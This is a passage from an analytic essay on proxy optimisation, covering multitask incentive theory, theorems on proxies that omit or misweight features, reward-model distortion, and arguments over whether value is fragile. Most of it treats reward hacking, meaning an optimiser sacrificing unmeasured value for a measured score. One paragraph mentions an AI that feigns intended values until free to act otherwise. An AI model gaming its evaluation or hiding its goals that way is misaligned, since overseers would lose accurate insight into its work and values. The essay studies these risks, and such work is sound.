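in which the negative terms express that teachers like some teaching for its own sake. With a fixed wage the teacher chooses e₁ = 4 and e₂ = 4. A bonus of α₁ changes this to e₁ = 4 + 4α₁/3 and e₂ = 4 − 2α₁/3. If each unit of either effort is worth 1 to the school and the test has no error, the formula gives α₁ = ½. Effort on basic skills rises to about 4.67 and effort on higher-order thinking falls to about 3.67, a drop of 8 per cent.

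A school that overlooked the unmeasured task would pay the full value of basic skills, α₁ = 1. The joint benefit would be the same as with no bonus, because the lost thinking skills and the teacher's extra effort would cancel the gain in basic skills. If higher-order thinking is worth 2 per unit, the best bonus is zero, and if it is worth 3, the best bonus is negative, so the school should pay teachers less for better test results. In a version with complementary tasks, where the term ½e₁e₂ has a minus sign and both skills are again worth 1, the best bonus is 1.5. The school pays more than basic skills are worth because rewarding them also improves higher-order thinking.

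The unrewarded task gets no more than the minimum effort if the two efforts are perfect substitutes, meaning that the cost depends only on e₁ + e₂. Any bonus on the other task, however small, then attracts all the effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a contractor who remodels a home. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and without these the job is worth nothing. The contractor enjoys working up to a certain number of hours and, on a fixed wage, doesn't mind how those hours are divided, so is willing to follow the owner's wishes. A bonus for punctuality would shift all those hours to finishing on time, so the best contract has no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. As in Theorem 1, the ignored activity falls to its minimum because it competes unit for unit with the measured one.

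The theory therefore predicts weak incentives where important work is hard to measure, and Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some supporting evidence. Anderson and Schmittlein found that, among electronics firms, the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales staff instead of using independent representatives. In fast food, franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of sales after royalties, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit incentive pay. These patterns concern the choice of contract and don't directly show anyone neglecting an unmeasured task. In a survey of the economics of incentives, Prendergast (1999) reports that recent empirical work had illustrated such shifts of effort towards rewarded activities.

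### Distorted performance measures

A measure can also cause trouble without omitting anything, if it rewards activities in the wrong proportions. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that contracts based on something other than the principal's objective generally fail to produce the best possible effort, even when the agent is indifferent to risk. In his model the agent's action has different effects on the measure and on the principal's objective in different circumstances. Let V be the value of another unit of effort to the principal and P its effect on the measure, both of which vary with the circumstances. The agent sees the circumstances before acting and receives α for each unit of the measure. If effort e costs ½e², the agent chooses e = αP, and the best rate is

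α = E[VP] / E[P²],

where E denotes the average over circumstances. This is the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin when one plots V against P, so a measure works well if it responds to effort in the same circumstances in which effort is valuable.

The same calculation applies to several tasks. Let v list the value of a unit of effort on each task, let p list its effect on the measure, and suppose effort e reduces the agent's payoff by half the sum of its squares. At pay rate α, the agent chooses e = αp, and the best rate without risk is α = (v·p)/(p·p). The resulting effort is the orthogonal projection of v onto the direction of p. The contract then achieves a fraction cos²θ of the best possible result, where θ is the angle between v and p.

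Suppose that two tasks are equally valuable, v = (1, 1). If the measure weights them p = (2, 1), the best contract produces efforts of 1.2 and 0.6 and achieves 90 per cent of the possible benefit. If it includes only the first task, p = (1, 0), the best contract achieves half. The omitted task stays at zero effort, the level the agent would choose without any contract. Each task has a separate cost, so working harder on one doesn't take anything from the other. The loss comes entirely from the agent having no incentive to work on the omitted task, whereas in Theorem 1 the optimiser takes resources away from the ignored components.

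The calculation also covers gaming, which is effort that raises the measure without creating value. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who passed test answers to pupils in 1989 to improve her performance rating. If gaming has no value but affects the measure three times as much as honest work, then v = (1, 0) and p = (1, 3). The best rate is 0.1, and the contract achieves only 10 per cent of the possible benefit. A higher rate would increase honest work, but it would increase gaming more.

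Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by two separate quantities, distortion and risk. In the calculation above, the angle θ represents distortion. Risk adds a positive term to the denominator of the rate, which becomes

α = (v·p) / (p·p + rσ²).

Averaging over many observations can reduce σ² and make the incentive safer to use, but it doesn't change the angle. A school that tests its pupils every week gets a more precise estimate of their basic skills but learns nothing about their curiosity.

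In both economic theories, the principal can limit the damage by lowering α, because the agent also cares about something else, such as the cost of effort or the pleasure of doing the work well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot has no other objective, so multiplying its proxy by 0.1 does not change which state it chooses.

### Agents that partly share the true objective

A trained AI system might fall between these cases, with some preference for good work in general and an additional preference for whatever its evaluators reward. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes software for examining reward models, which are trained on human judgements to score outputs and then used as proxies in training. One of the software's tools adapts a distortion index from an economic framework that applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's approach to AI agents.

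The framework has five assumptions. The quality of the agent's work has several dimensions; evaluation covers only some of them; training makes the agent respond to evaluation; the agent has a limited budget of effort; and new tools create new combinations whose quality matters. Each dimension i has a true weight wᵢ, and each measured dimension also has a weight rᵢ in the evaluation. A number λ between 0 and 1 expresses how much of the agent's objective comes from evaluation, and the remaining share, 1 − λ, comes from the true weights. The agent then acts on the effective weights

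λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured dimension,

(1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured one.

The distortion index Dᵢ is the effective weight divided by the true weight. For an unmeasured dimension it is always 1 − λ.

An agent divides 10 units of effort between two tasks, each with a true weight of 1. Evaluators measure only one of the tasks and give it a weight of 1. Each task's output is the square root of the effort spent on it. At the agent's optimum, moving a little effort between the tasks makes no difference to its objective, so the effort on each task is proportional to the square of the task's effective weight. With λ = 0.5, the effective weights are 1 and 0.5, so the agent spends 8 units on the measured task and 2 on the unmeasured one.

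| λ | Effort on measured task | Effort on unmeasured task | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 0.9 | 9.90 | 0.10 | 3.46 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At λ = 0.5, effort on the unmeasured task falls by 60 per cent, but total value falls by only 5 per cent because extra output from the measured task makes up for most of the loss. At λ = 0.9, the unmeasured task gets almost no effort and total value is 23 per cent lower. At λ = 1, the agent cares only about evaluation, which gives the result of Theorem 1. At any λ below 1, the agent still puts some effort into the unmeasured task, because the first bit of effort on a task with square-root output is extremely productive.

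According to the framework's Proposition 1, the agent under-invests in whatever evaluation doesn't cover. With a fixed budget and diminishing returns, this happens because evaluation raises the effective weights of the measured dimensions relative to the unmeasured ones. If one unmeasured dimension got its ideal effort or more, every other unmeasured dimension would too, and every measured dimension would get more than its ideal effort, so the total would exceed the budget. The unmeasured dimensions must therefore get less than their ideal effort, as long as λ is above 0 and evaluation gives a positive weight to at least one measured dimension.

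With a fixed budget, only the ratio between the indices of different tasks affects the allocation, so one task's index can't show whether its allocation is distorted. In the example with λ = 0.5, the measured task has an index of exactly 1, but the agent spends 8 units on it instead of 5. If every task had an index of 0.5, the agent would still allocate its budget correctly.

### Does the distortion grow with the number of tools?

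This last property matters for an argument about AI agents that use many tools. T tools form T(T − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair may interact in a way that needs testing. If the testing budget grows roughly in proportion to T, the share of pairs tested approaches zero as T grows. Under the framework, the distortion therefore increases without bound.

The counting is correct, but the conclusion also requires distortion to increase whenever the unmeasured share does. This is false when evaluators measure nothing, because every effective weight is then (1 − λ)wᵢ. All the weights have shrunk by the same factor, so the agent divides its budget optimally and the allocation is not distorted.

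In a numerical example of the rise and fall, every pair of tools is a task with a true weight of 1 and square-root output. Evaluators test four pairs per tool, each tested pair gets a weight of 1, and λ is 0.9.

| Tools | Pairs | Tested pairs | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 40 | 5% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 400 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 4,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 40,000 | 3% |

The loss is relative to the best use of the same effort. It is greatest when about one pair in eleven is tested, because the tested pairs then absorb most of the effort while most of the possible value lies elsewhere. Beyond that point, there are so many untested pairs that even their small individual shares add up to nearly the whole budget. More generally, if evaluators test a share s of the tasks, the agent achieves a fraction

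(s + (1 − s)(1 − λ)) / √(s + (1 − s)(1 − λ)²)

of the best possible value. This equals 1 both when s = 0 and when s = 1. Its lowest value is 2√(1 − λ)/(2 − λ), however many tools there are, so the loss can never exceed about 6 per cent for λ = 0.5 or about 43 per cent for λ = 0.9.

The claim holds if we add an assumption about the evaluation weights. Suppose evaluators test only one of N equally important tasks but give it a weight of N, as if it stood for all of them. With λ = 0.5, the agent loses about 45 per cent of the possible value when N = 10 and about 80 per cent when N = 100, and the loss approaches 100 per cent as N grows. A single benchmark that decides whether a company releases a product might work like this. So the danger depends on both how small the measured part is and how strongly evaluators reward it.

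If the budget isn't fixed and the agent instead chooses how much to work, with a constant penalty per unit of effort, a smaller effective weight reduces effort even when all the weights shrink together. For square-root output, the net value of each unmeasured task is then below its best possible value by a fraction λ², which is 25 per cent for λ = 0.5 and 81 per cent for λ = 0.9. The overall loss in this version increases with the unmeasured share, but it can't exceed λ² of the total.

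A reward model gives a single score, but that score can depend on many qualities of the work, so counting the scores an evaluator reports does not show how many dimensions it measures. If the score were the correctly weighted sum of the outputs of all N tasks, an agent that maximised it would divide its effort perfectly. How well the agent divides its effort depends on which changes in the work leave the score unchanged or change it by the wrong amount.

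Applying any of these formulas to a real system requires estimates of the weights, which Nadaf's experiments show are hard to obtain. Nadaf identified patterns of internal activity associated with six concepts in Skywork, an openly available reward model, then added each pattern at varying strengths and recorded the change in score. The score rose by about 1.00 per unit for agreement, 0.91 for verbosity and 0.85 for helpfulness. The six patterns probably overlap, since the score rose for both confidence and hedging, which are close to opposites. That makes it unsafe to treat these figures as effective weights and conclude that Skywork favours agreeing with the user over helping. When Nadaf compared actual texts instead, Skywork gave the more confident versions lower scores, although this test used only two pairs.

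Nadaf's version of the distortion index avoids estimating these weights. It scores how well a set of test questions covers each quality and treats poor coverage as distortion, so it measures a different quantity from Dᵢ. Nadaf proposes to check the index by building a reward model whose evaluation deliberately leaves out one quality, calculating the index, and then training a language model against that reward model to see whether the quality the index predicts will deteriorate is the one that does. Nadaf leaves this experiment to future work.

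## When the loss of ignored components does harm

By Theorem 1, an optimiser that converges leaves every ignored feature at its lower bound, so the damage depends partly on how low that bound is. In the budget example, happiness x₁ and beauty x₂ satisfy 2^(x₁) + 2^(x₂) ≤ 20, the true utility is x₁ + x₂, and the proxy is x₁. The final true utility is about 4.25 if beauty's lower bound is 0, about 2.30 if it is −2, and about −5.68 if it is −10.

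### Losses without limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a second theorem about when such losses can be arbitrarily large. Its condition, which Neth calls Compactness, is that for every number r, the set of states x with c(x) ≤ 0 and true utility at least r is compact. The definition of this set does not use the lower bounds.

A set of points in n-dimensional space is compact if it is closed, meaning it includes its own edge, and bounded, meaning it fits inside a large enough box. The set here is always closed because u and c are continuous, so it is compact if it is bounded. In that case, any large enough change to the world leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than r.

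By Theorem 2, Compactness is equivalent to the following. For every r, every continuous and strictly increasing subset proxy, and every feature k that this proxy ignores, there is a number B such that

if bₖ < B, then u(x(t)) < r at all sufficiently late times t.

Here x(t) is the state at time t on any path along which the proxy score approaches its highest attainable value or grows without limit. A low enough bound on one ignored feature is sufficient. Since r can be any number, utility can end up below any level.

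If the path converges, the proof that Compactness has this consequence is short. The set of feasible states with utility at least r is bounded, so xₖ has a lowest value B in that set. If bₖ is below B, xₖ ends at bₖ by Theorem 1, so the final state is outside the set. Since the final state is feasible, its utility must be less than r. In the budget example, happiness cannot exceed log₂ 20, or about 4.32, so a utility of at least −100 requires a beauty of at least about −104.32. If beauty's lower bound is below that, the proxy's optimum has a utility of less than −100.

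Neth gives an example without Compactness, in which states are feasible if x₁ + x₂ ≤ 5 and the true utility is x₁ + 2x₂. States such as (−96, 50) and (−996, 500) are feasible and have utility 4, so no bounded box contains all the feasible states with utility at least 4. If the proxy is x₂, the optimiser ends with x₁ at its lower bound b₁ and a utility of 10 − b₁, which rises as b₁ falls, because each unit decrease in x₁ allows a unit increase in x₂, which counts twice as much. But if the proxy is x₁, the final utility is 5 + b₂, which falls without limit as b₂ falls. So when Compactness fails, some subset proxy does not cause unlimited loss, though others may.

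Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a sufficient condition that is easier to check. They define the sensitivity of a feature as

(∂u/∂xᵢ) / (∂c/∂xᵢ),

which is roughly the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. Compactness holds if each sensitivity never rises as its feature increases and tends to zero as the feature grows, if u and c are both sums of separate terms for each feature, and if every marginal cost ∂c/∂xᵢ stays above some fixed positive number. Each unit of resources taken from an ignored feature then loses at least a certain amount of utility, while the measured features turn additional units into less and less. Eventually the exchange is a net loss, and the loss keeps growing. The budget example has Compactness without meeting the condition on marginal cost, because the cost of beauty, 2^(x₂), flattens out as beauty falls.

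### Two objections to Compactness

Theorem 2 implies harm only if the lower bounds are low enough, and Neth objects that they might not be. In the budget example, optimising happiness from (2, 2) slightly raises utility, even though Compactness holds. The same optimisation would lower utility only if beauty's lower bound were below about −0.26. Some features also have natural lower bounds. A video feed can't be less diverse than one that repeats the same clip forever, so a theorem about arbitrarily low diversity doesn't establish how bad the worst feed is.

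Neth also objects that Compactness excludes every utility function that is bounded below. If no state is worth less than some number m, then the affordable states worth at least m are simply all the affordable states. These include states with arbitrarily low features, so the set is not bounded. Replacing x₁ + x₂ in the budget example by

1 / (1 + e^(−(x₁ + x₂)))

gives a utility between 0 and 1 that ranks all states exactly as before. The best state is still (3.32, 3.32) and the proxy still leads to the corner, but Compactness now fails.

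This objection does not affect the mechanism behind Theorem 2. The argument from Compactness to loss treats each r separately, so we can require compact sets only for values of r above the lowest level that utility approaches. Low enough bounds then bring utility as close as we like to that level. With the rescaled utility and a bound of −10 for beauty, the proxy's optimum has a utility of about 0.003, and the best state about 0.999. The objection about bounds that are not low enough also applies to this version.

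### Comparisons with the best state and with the starting state

Neth replaces Compactness with two conditions that compare particular states.

**Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one ignored feature is above its lower bound.

**Actual Balance** holds when some ignored feature starts above its lower bound and the starting state is better than every feasible state in which that feature is at its bound.

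By Theorem 1, all ignored features are at their bounds at the proxy's optimum. Under Minimal Balance, this optimum therefore cannot be the best feasible state, and under Actual Balance, it must be worse than the starting state. Minimal Balance holds in the budget example because beauty is about 3.32 in the best state. Whether Actual Balance holds depends on the starting state. No feasible state with beauty at 0 is worth more than about 4.25, so the condition holds at (3, 3), which is worth 6, and fails at (2, 2), which is worth 4.

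Minimal Balance can fail even if Compactness holds. Suppose, in a variant of one of Neth's examples, that the constraint weights beauty (x₂) eight times as heavily as happiness (x₁), so that 2^(x₁) + 8·2^(x₂) ≤ 20, and that the true utility is 2x₁ + x₂. If beauty has a lower bound of 0, the best feasible state is about (3.58, 0), and optimizing a proxy that counts only happiness leads to it. Neglecting beauty is right in this case, but it would be wrong if the lower bound were below about −0.26. With a bound of −1, for example, the proxy's optimum has a true utility of 7, while the best feasible state has about 7.2.

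The conditions also differ in how much meaning they require of the numbers u(x).

| Condition | What it guarantees | What must be meaningful about u |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Utility below any chosen level, if an ignored feature's bound is low enough | The relative sizes of differences in utility |
| Minimal Balance | An outcome worse than the best feasible state | Which states are best |
| Actual Balance | An outcome worse than the starting state | The ranking of states |

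Compactness still holds after a change of units or zero point (replacing u by au + b with a > 0), but it can fail under other rescalings that preserve the ranking. Actual Balance still holds under every rescaling that preserves the ranking, and Neth adds that the ranking need not cover every pair of states. So someone who doubts that value can be expressed in numbers can still accept the argument from Actual Balance.

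Neth supports Actual Balance by appealing to the idea that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, and to Chesterton's Fence, the principle that we should not remove a fence before we know why somebody put it up. This is plausible for a department that already does decent research, but less so where the starting point is poor, since almost any large gain in the measured features may then outweigh the loss in the unmeasured ones, as at (2, 2).

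Actual Balance is also stronger than necessary for the argument, because it requires that the loss of one particular ignored feature outweigh everything else. In a version of the budget example with a third feature, the constraint is 2^(x₁) + 2^(x₂) + 2^(x₃) ≤ 20 and the utility is the sum of all three features. The starting state (2, 2, 1) is worth 5, and the best state without x₂ or without x₃ is worth about 6.50. Losing either one alone could therefore be worthwhile, so Actual Balance fails. But optimising a proxy that counts only x₁ still does harm, because it leads to (4.17, 0, 0), which is worth about 4.17. It would be enough for the starting state to be better than every feasible state in which all the ignored features are at their bounds.

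To measure the damage, Neth defines two kinds of proxy loss. If x⁰ is the starting state and x* the proxy's optimum, then

ideal proxy loss = max u(x) − u(x*),

actual proxy loss = u(x⁰) − u(x*),

where the maximum is over feasible states. In the original budget example the ideal loss is about 2.40 from any starting point. The actual loss is about 1.75 from (3, 3) and about −0.25 from (2, 2), where the minus sign indicates a gain. If there are several proxy optima, Neth suggests using the one with the lowest true utility. Subtracting utilities makes sense only if their differences mean something, so these measures need more than a ranking.

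The ideal loss also shows how much utility it is worth giving up to find out the true utility and maximise it instead of the proxy. In the example, this is up to 2.40 units, assuming the only alternative is to maximise the proxy. If doing nothing is also an option, the limit falls to about 0.64, because the best feasible state is only that much better than the status quo at (3, 3).

These guarantees cover only the state where optimisation ends, and the net harm can come late, as in the recommender example. If the optimiser starts at (3, 3) and uses the spare resources for happiness before taking any from beauty, utility rises from 6 to 6.58, then falls back to 6 at (4, 2). Utility drops below its starting value only when the optimiser gives up the last two units of beauty for another quarter of a unit of happiness.

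### Proxies that include every feature

The results so far concern proxies that leave features out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that including every feature may not be enough to prevent harm if the proxy weights them wrongly.

In this model, an optimiser starts from a probability distribution over states and shifts it towards states with high proxy scores. When the optimiser's power, k, is 0, the distribution is unchanged. As k grows, the expected proxy score never falls, and the probability concentrates on states with the highest possible scores. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies the initial probability of each state x by e^(k·f(x)), where f(x) is the proxy score, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

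A proxy is η-catastrophic if, for every starting distribution and every optimiser of this kind, the expected true utility ends at or below η in the limit of unlimited power. η can be anything from the lowest attainable utility up to, but not including, the highest. The term therefore covers mild losses: a proxy that always leaves expected true utility 1 per cent below the best attainable is η-catastrophic for a suitable η. Cross and colleagues call a proxy "catastrophic", without the η, when η is the lowest attainable utility.

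Their Theorem 6.1 concerns tradeoff proxies. Both the proxy and the true utility are continuous and strictly increasing in every feature, and the feasible set is bounded. The Pareto frontier consists of the states where raising any feature requires lowering another, plus any limiting states on the edge of the set. By the theorem, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if some state on the frontier has a true utility of η or less. Maximizing a tradeoff proxy always leads to the frontier, but any point on the frontier can be the unique maximum of some tradeoff proxy.

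Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an AI agent that runs a restaurant and whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, it can buy expensive ingredients for a few good meals or cheap ones for many poor meals. The frontier of achievable outcomes includes the point with the most meals and no satisfaction, so some proxy that increases with satisfaction is still maximized where satisfaction is zero.

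In the budget example, the worst points on the frontier are the corners, which are worth about 4.25. A proxy that includes every feature therefore has the same worst case as the proxy that ignores beauty. When the true weights are equal, it is easy to calculate how wrong the weights have to be for a proxy a·x₁ + x₂.

| Weight a on happiness | Final state | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 |
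| 2 | (3.74, 2.74) | 6.47 |
| 4 | (4, 2) | 6 |
| 9 | (4.17, 1) | 5.17 |
| 19 or more | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |

Doubling one weight lowers utility by less than 3 per cent of its best value, and beauty disappears only when the weight on happiness is 19 times too large. If beauty's bound were −10, the worst corner would be much worse, but reaching it would require a weight above 20,000.

This behaviour has a general explanation. Suppose that all features are non-negative, that the true utility and the proxy are both weighted sums with positive weights, and that the proxy distorts the relative weights by at most a factor R. After rescaling, f(x) lies between u(x) and R·u(x) in every state. If y is the best feasible state, then

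u(x*) ≥ f(x*)/R ≥ f(y)/R ≥ u(y)/R,

so the proxy's optimum keeps at least a fraction 1/R of the best utility, whatever the shape of the feasible set. Omitting a feature amounts to an infinite R, for which the bound guarantees nothing.

Under the conditions of Theorem 2, every proxy that omits a feature does harm, whereas Theorem 6.1 shows only that some proxy with badly chosen weights does. In some feasible sets, no tradeoff proxy does any harm. For example, if happiness and beauty range independently from 0 to 4, the only state on the frontier is (4, 4), and every tradeoff proxy leads there. A tradeoff proxy can be fully catastrophic only if the feasible set contains a state that has no other state above or below it in every respect. Cross and colleagues consider such sets possible but not very natural.

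### Proxies that are almost right almost everywhere

The bound above requires the proxy to be roughly right in every feasible state, which nobody can establish by checking a sample. Cross and colleagues examine the case where developers can guarantee only that the proxy disagrees with the true utility in few states.

In one example, an AI agent controls two railway switches as two trains approach. The true utility is 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and 0 if both turn, because they crash. The proxy matches these values except that it assigns 1 to the crash. For a Boltzmann optimiser that starts with equal probabilities, the chance of a crash is 25 per cent at optimisation strength k = 0, about 31 per cent at k = 1 and about 70 per cent at k = 10. If the number of states is finite, utilities range from 0 to 1 and no state has a true utility of 1, a catastrophic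 proxy exists whenever the guarantee permits an error in even one state. With 20 switches, the proxy would have to be right in more than a million states.

The requirement is less strict if people regard some states as perfect. A catastrophic proxy must then underrate every perfect state and overrate the worst one. With 1,000 states, 99 of them perfect, and at least three different levels of true utility, it has to be wrong about at least 10 per cent of the states.

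Their continuous model has no comparable protection. In it, a state is a point in an n-dimensional cube, and both functions are continuous and take all values from 0 to 1. Developers draw states at random from some probability density, and the proxy passes the test if the chance that it is wrong by more than α is below β. Theorem 5.1 states that for any positive α and β, some catastrophic proxy passes the test.

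The construction clips the true utility to the range from λ to 1 − λ, with λ smaller than α. It then adds a narrow spike to 1 at one of the worst states and a narrow dip to 0 elsewhere, so the values again range from 0 to 1. The top of the spike is the proxy's only maximum, and random sampling almost never hits the spike or the dip.

Suppose the true utility is u(x) = x for x between 0 and 1, sampling is uniform, and λ = 0.01. The proxy has a spike from x = 0 to x = 0.0002 and a dip that extends 0.0002 to each side of x = 0.5. It is then within 0.01 of the true utility in 99.94 per cent of cases, and 1,000 random checks have an 82 per cent chance of missing the spike. A Boltzmann optimiser that starts from the uniform distribution also puts little probability on the spike until its power is high. At a power of 500, the spike holds about 0.5 per cent of the probability and the expected true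 utility is about 0.99. At 1,500, the spike holds about 98 per cent and the expected true utility is about 0.02.

In higher dimensions, a spike can be fairly wide and still occupy very little volume. A ball of radius 0.1 inside a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes up less than one billionth of the volume. A proxy could therefore be wrong across a fairly large range of every variable and still pass almost any test based on uniform sampling.

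Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such proxies exist. They call the spiked proxy "not particularly natural" and expect that most natural proxies that pass a strict test would serve people well. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. They suggest a distribution that favours simple functions, because there is evidence that machine learning favours them too. The probability of any given function would then depend heavily on the language used to measure simplicity.

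### Whether value is fragile

The idea that small errors in a goal can destroy nearly all value goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). Yudkowsky claimed that a future not shaped by goals that inherit human morality reliably and in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". He argued that value has several dimensions and that, for some of them, losing just that one would make the future worthless. One of his examples is boredom, without which an optimiser might replay a single perfect moment for ever.

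Yudkowsky's claim goes further than the theorems about omitted features, because it depends on how the dimensions combine. If the true utility in the budget example is the sum x₁ + x₂, the proxy's optimum still has 64 per cent of the best attainable value. If the true utility is the product x₁·x₂, the proxy's optimum has no value, because beauty is zero. Optimising happiness then does harm whether it starts from (2, 2) or (3, 3). The claim is more plausible for dimensions that work like factors in a product, as when a world is full of pleasures but nobody is conscious to enjoy them.

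Even with a product, an error in the weights may do little damage. An optimiser that maximises x₁²·x₂ instead of x₁·x₂ ends at about (3.63, 2.93) and loses about 4 per cent of the best value. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) argues that Yudkowsky's examples show that value does not survive setting one of its components to zero, but are little evidence about smaller changes. She gives the example of a child who draws a face from memory and might forget the nose, whereas AI systems that learned from photographs almost never produce faces without one. Likewise, someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a system that learns them from large amounts of data is less likely to.

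Grace also argues that small differences in values need not be catastrophic, because people already differ from one another. Human values occupy a region, and one person might reach different points in it depending on how their reflection went. Leaving the future to an AI system whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, in expectation, than leaving it to other people. She concedes that this could still be a huge loss for someone whose own values would produce a far better future than other people's. Nobody knows how close an AI system's values need to be to human values.

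She adds that she can't describe a slight difference in utility functions that would plausibly remain after training and would be an absolute disaster. The spiked proxy is a formal example of a slight difference with a disastrous optimum, but Cross and colleagues do not show that training would produce such a proxy. The comparison with faces also has a weakness, because a face generator produces typical faces, whereas an optimiser searches for the state with the highest score. An error that almost never appears in a typical sample can therefore determine the optimiser's result.

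Values that are close to the intended ones in training may also not stay close. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) paraphrases a core argument of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that knowing a mind came from training on data doesn't help us much to predict what it will want outside that context. Grace accepts a related exception, in which a system that understood its situation might pretend to have the intended values until it was free to act on others. The difference between its values and the intended ones could then be arbitrarily large.

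People may reach a good future even if only a few possible futures are good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares this to building aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers aimed for those shapes. An optimiser aims for its proxy, so the comparison is reassuring only if people can keep correcting that proxy.

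Fragility also matters less if nobody optimises the proxy to its limit. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that developers don't need to build systems with long-term goals that we would be happy to see "optimized extremely hard". An imperfect proxy can be safe at one level of optimisation and dangerous at another. In the one-dimensional example with the spike, the proxy works well at a power of 500 but is disastrous at 1,500, and the utility achieved at 500 gives almost no indication of this change.

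## When ignored components follow the measured ones

Theorem 1 assumes that an optimiser can lower one feature without changing the others, then use the resources this frees to raise the measured ones. Critics object that real features are rarely so easy to change separately. A hospital that hires nurses to shorten its waiting times will probably also make fewer medication mistakes, even if nobody counts them. If most ways of raising the measured features also raise the ignored ones, a proxy with omissions may work well for a long time.

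How far the objection holds depends on what the optimiser can do. It may be limited to choosing among outcomes that an existing process produces, as an editor chooses among submitted articles, or it may be able to act on the world and produce new combinations of features.

### Selecting from a reference distribution

Let m be the measured component, h the ignored one, and p₀(m, h) the reference distribution, which describes how often each combination occurs before optimisation. Developers who train a language model against a proxy g(m) often penalise departures from p₀. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution p and the old one,

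D(p‖p₀) = Σ p(m, h) · log [p(m, h) / p₀(m, h)],

where the sum runs over all combinations. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The optimiser then maximises

E[g(m)] − β·D(p‖p₀),

where E is the average under p and the positive number β sets the strength of the penalty.

We can write any distribution as p(m)·p(h | m), where p(h | m) is the distribution of h among outcomes with a given m. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the penalty has two parts:

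D(p‖p₀) = D(p(m)‖p₀(m)) + E[D(p(h | m)‖p₀(h | m))].

The proxy depends only on p(m), so changing p(h | m) can't raise it. Any departure from p₀(h | m) makes the second part of the penalty positive, so the optimum keeps p(h | m) equal to p₀(h | m).

To find p(m), let q(m) = p₀(m)·e^(g(m)/β)/Z, where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives β·log Z − β·D(p(m)‖q(m)), which is highest when p(m) = q(m). The optimal distribution is therefore that of the Boltzmann optimiser, with power k = 1/β:

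p*(m, h) = p₀(m, h)·e^(g(m)/β) / Z.

Suppose that half of a model's answers are long, that 30 per cent of the long answers and 10 per cent of the short ones contain an error, and that the proxy gives 1 point for a long answer and 0 for a short one. The overall error rate is initially 20 per cent. With β = 0.46, the optimum makes 90 per cent of the answers long, which raises the error rate to 28 per cent. The ignored component changes only because the proportion of long answers changes. Long and short answers each contain errors as often as before, so the overall rate approaches 30 per cent as β approaches zero but never exceeds it.

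The same is true of best-of-n sampling, which draws n outcomes from p₀ and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If the score is m and ties are broken at random, the choice depends only on the values of m, so the distribution of h given m is again unchanged. An OpenAI article on the mathematics of this method gives its KL divergence from p₀ as log n − (n − 1)/n. The divergence is therefore about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 samples, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples.

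If m and h are jointly normal, the average of h for a given m lies on a straight line:

E[h | m] = μₕ + ρ·(σₕ/σₘ)·(m − μₘ),

where μ stands for a mean, σ for a standard deviation and ρ for the correlation between m and h. With unit variances, the best of 1,000 samples has an m about 3.24 above average. If the correlation is 0.5, h rises by about 1.62 on average, although nobody selected for it. If the correlation is −0.5, h falls by the same amount. These are averages, and a single choice can turn out differently. Even with the positive correlation, the selected outcome has a below-average h about 3 per cent of the time.

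Both m and h rise slowly as the number of samples grows. Going from a thousand samples to a million raises the expected m of the best sample from about 3.24 above average to about 4.86, so with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 the gain in h grows by only 0.8. Under a KL penalty with g(m) = m, the optimum shifts the distribution of m by some distance d, which gives a KL divergence of d²/2 nats. A divergence of K nats therefore moves m by √(2K) and h by ρ√(2K).

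Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a related limit for proxies trained on M comparisons between pairs of responses. If the true rewards of the responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the average true reward can rise by at most

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and one response in a thousand relevant, a divergence beyond about 6.4 nats can't raise this limit any further. In their experiments a large reward model supplied the comparisons and smaller models learned from them. A law of this form accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results, which suggests that picking the best of many normal draws is a fair model of what such optimisation achieves.

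### Two kinds of independence

People who analyse proxies often assume that two quantities are independent, and what happens to the ignored component depends on which two they choose. Let the proxy be m and the true utility be V = m + h, where h is the ignored component. If m and h are independent, selecting on m leaves the distribution of h unchanged, and V rises on average by as much as m does.

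A different assumption is that the true utility V is independent of the proxy's error, m − V. This error equals −h, so V must be independent of h. Since m = V − h, outcomes with a high m then tend to have a high V and a low h. Selection therefore lowers the ignored component, even though the assumed error sounds like harmless noise. The changes below are averages for the best of 1,000 samples. V and h have unit variance in the last row, and m and h have unit variance in the others.

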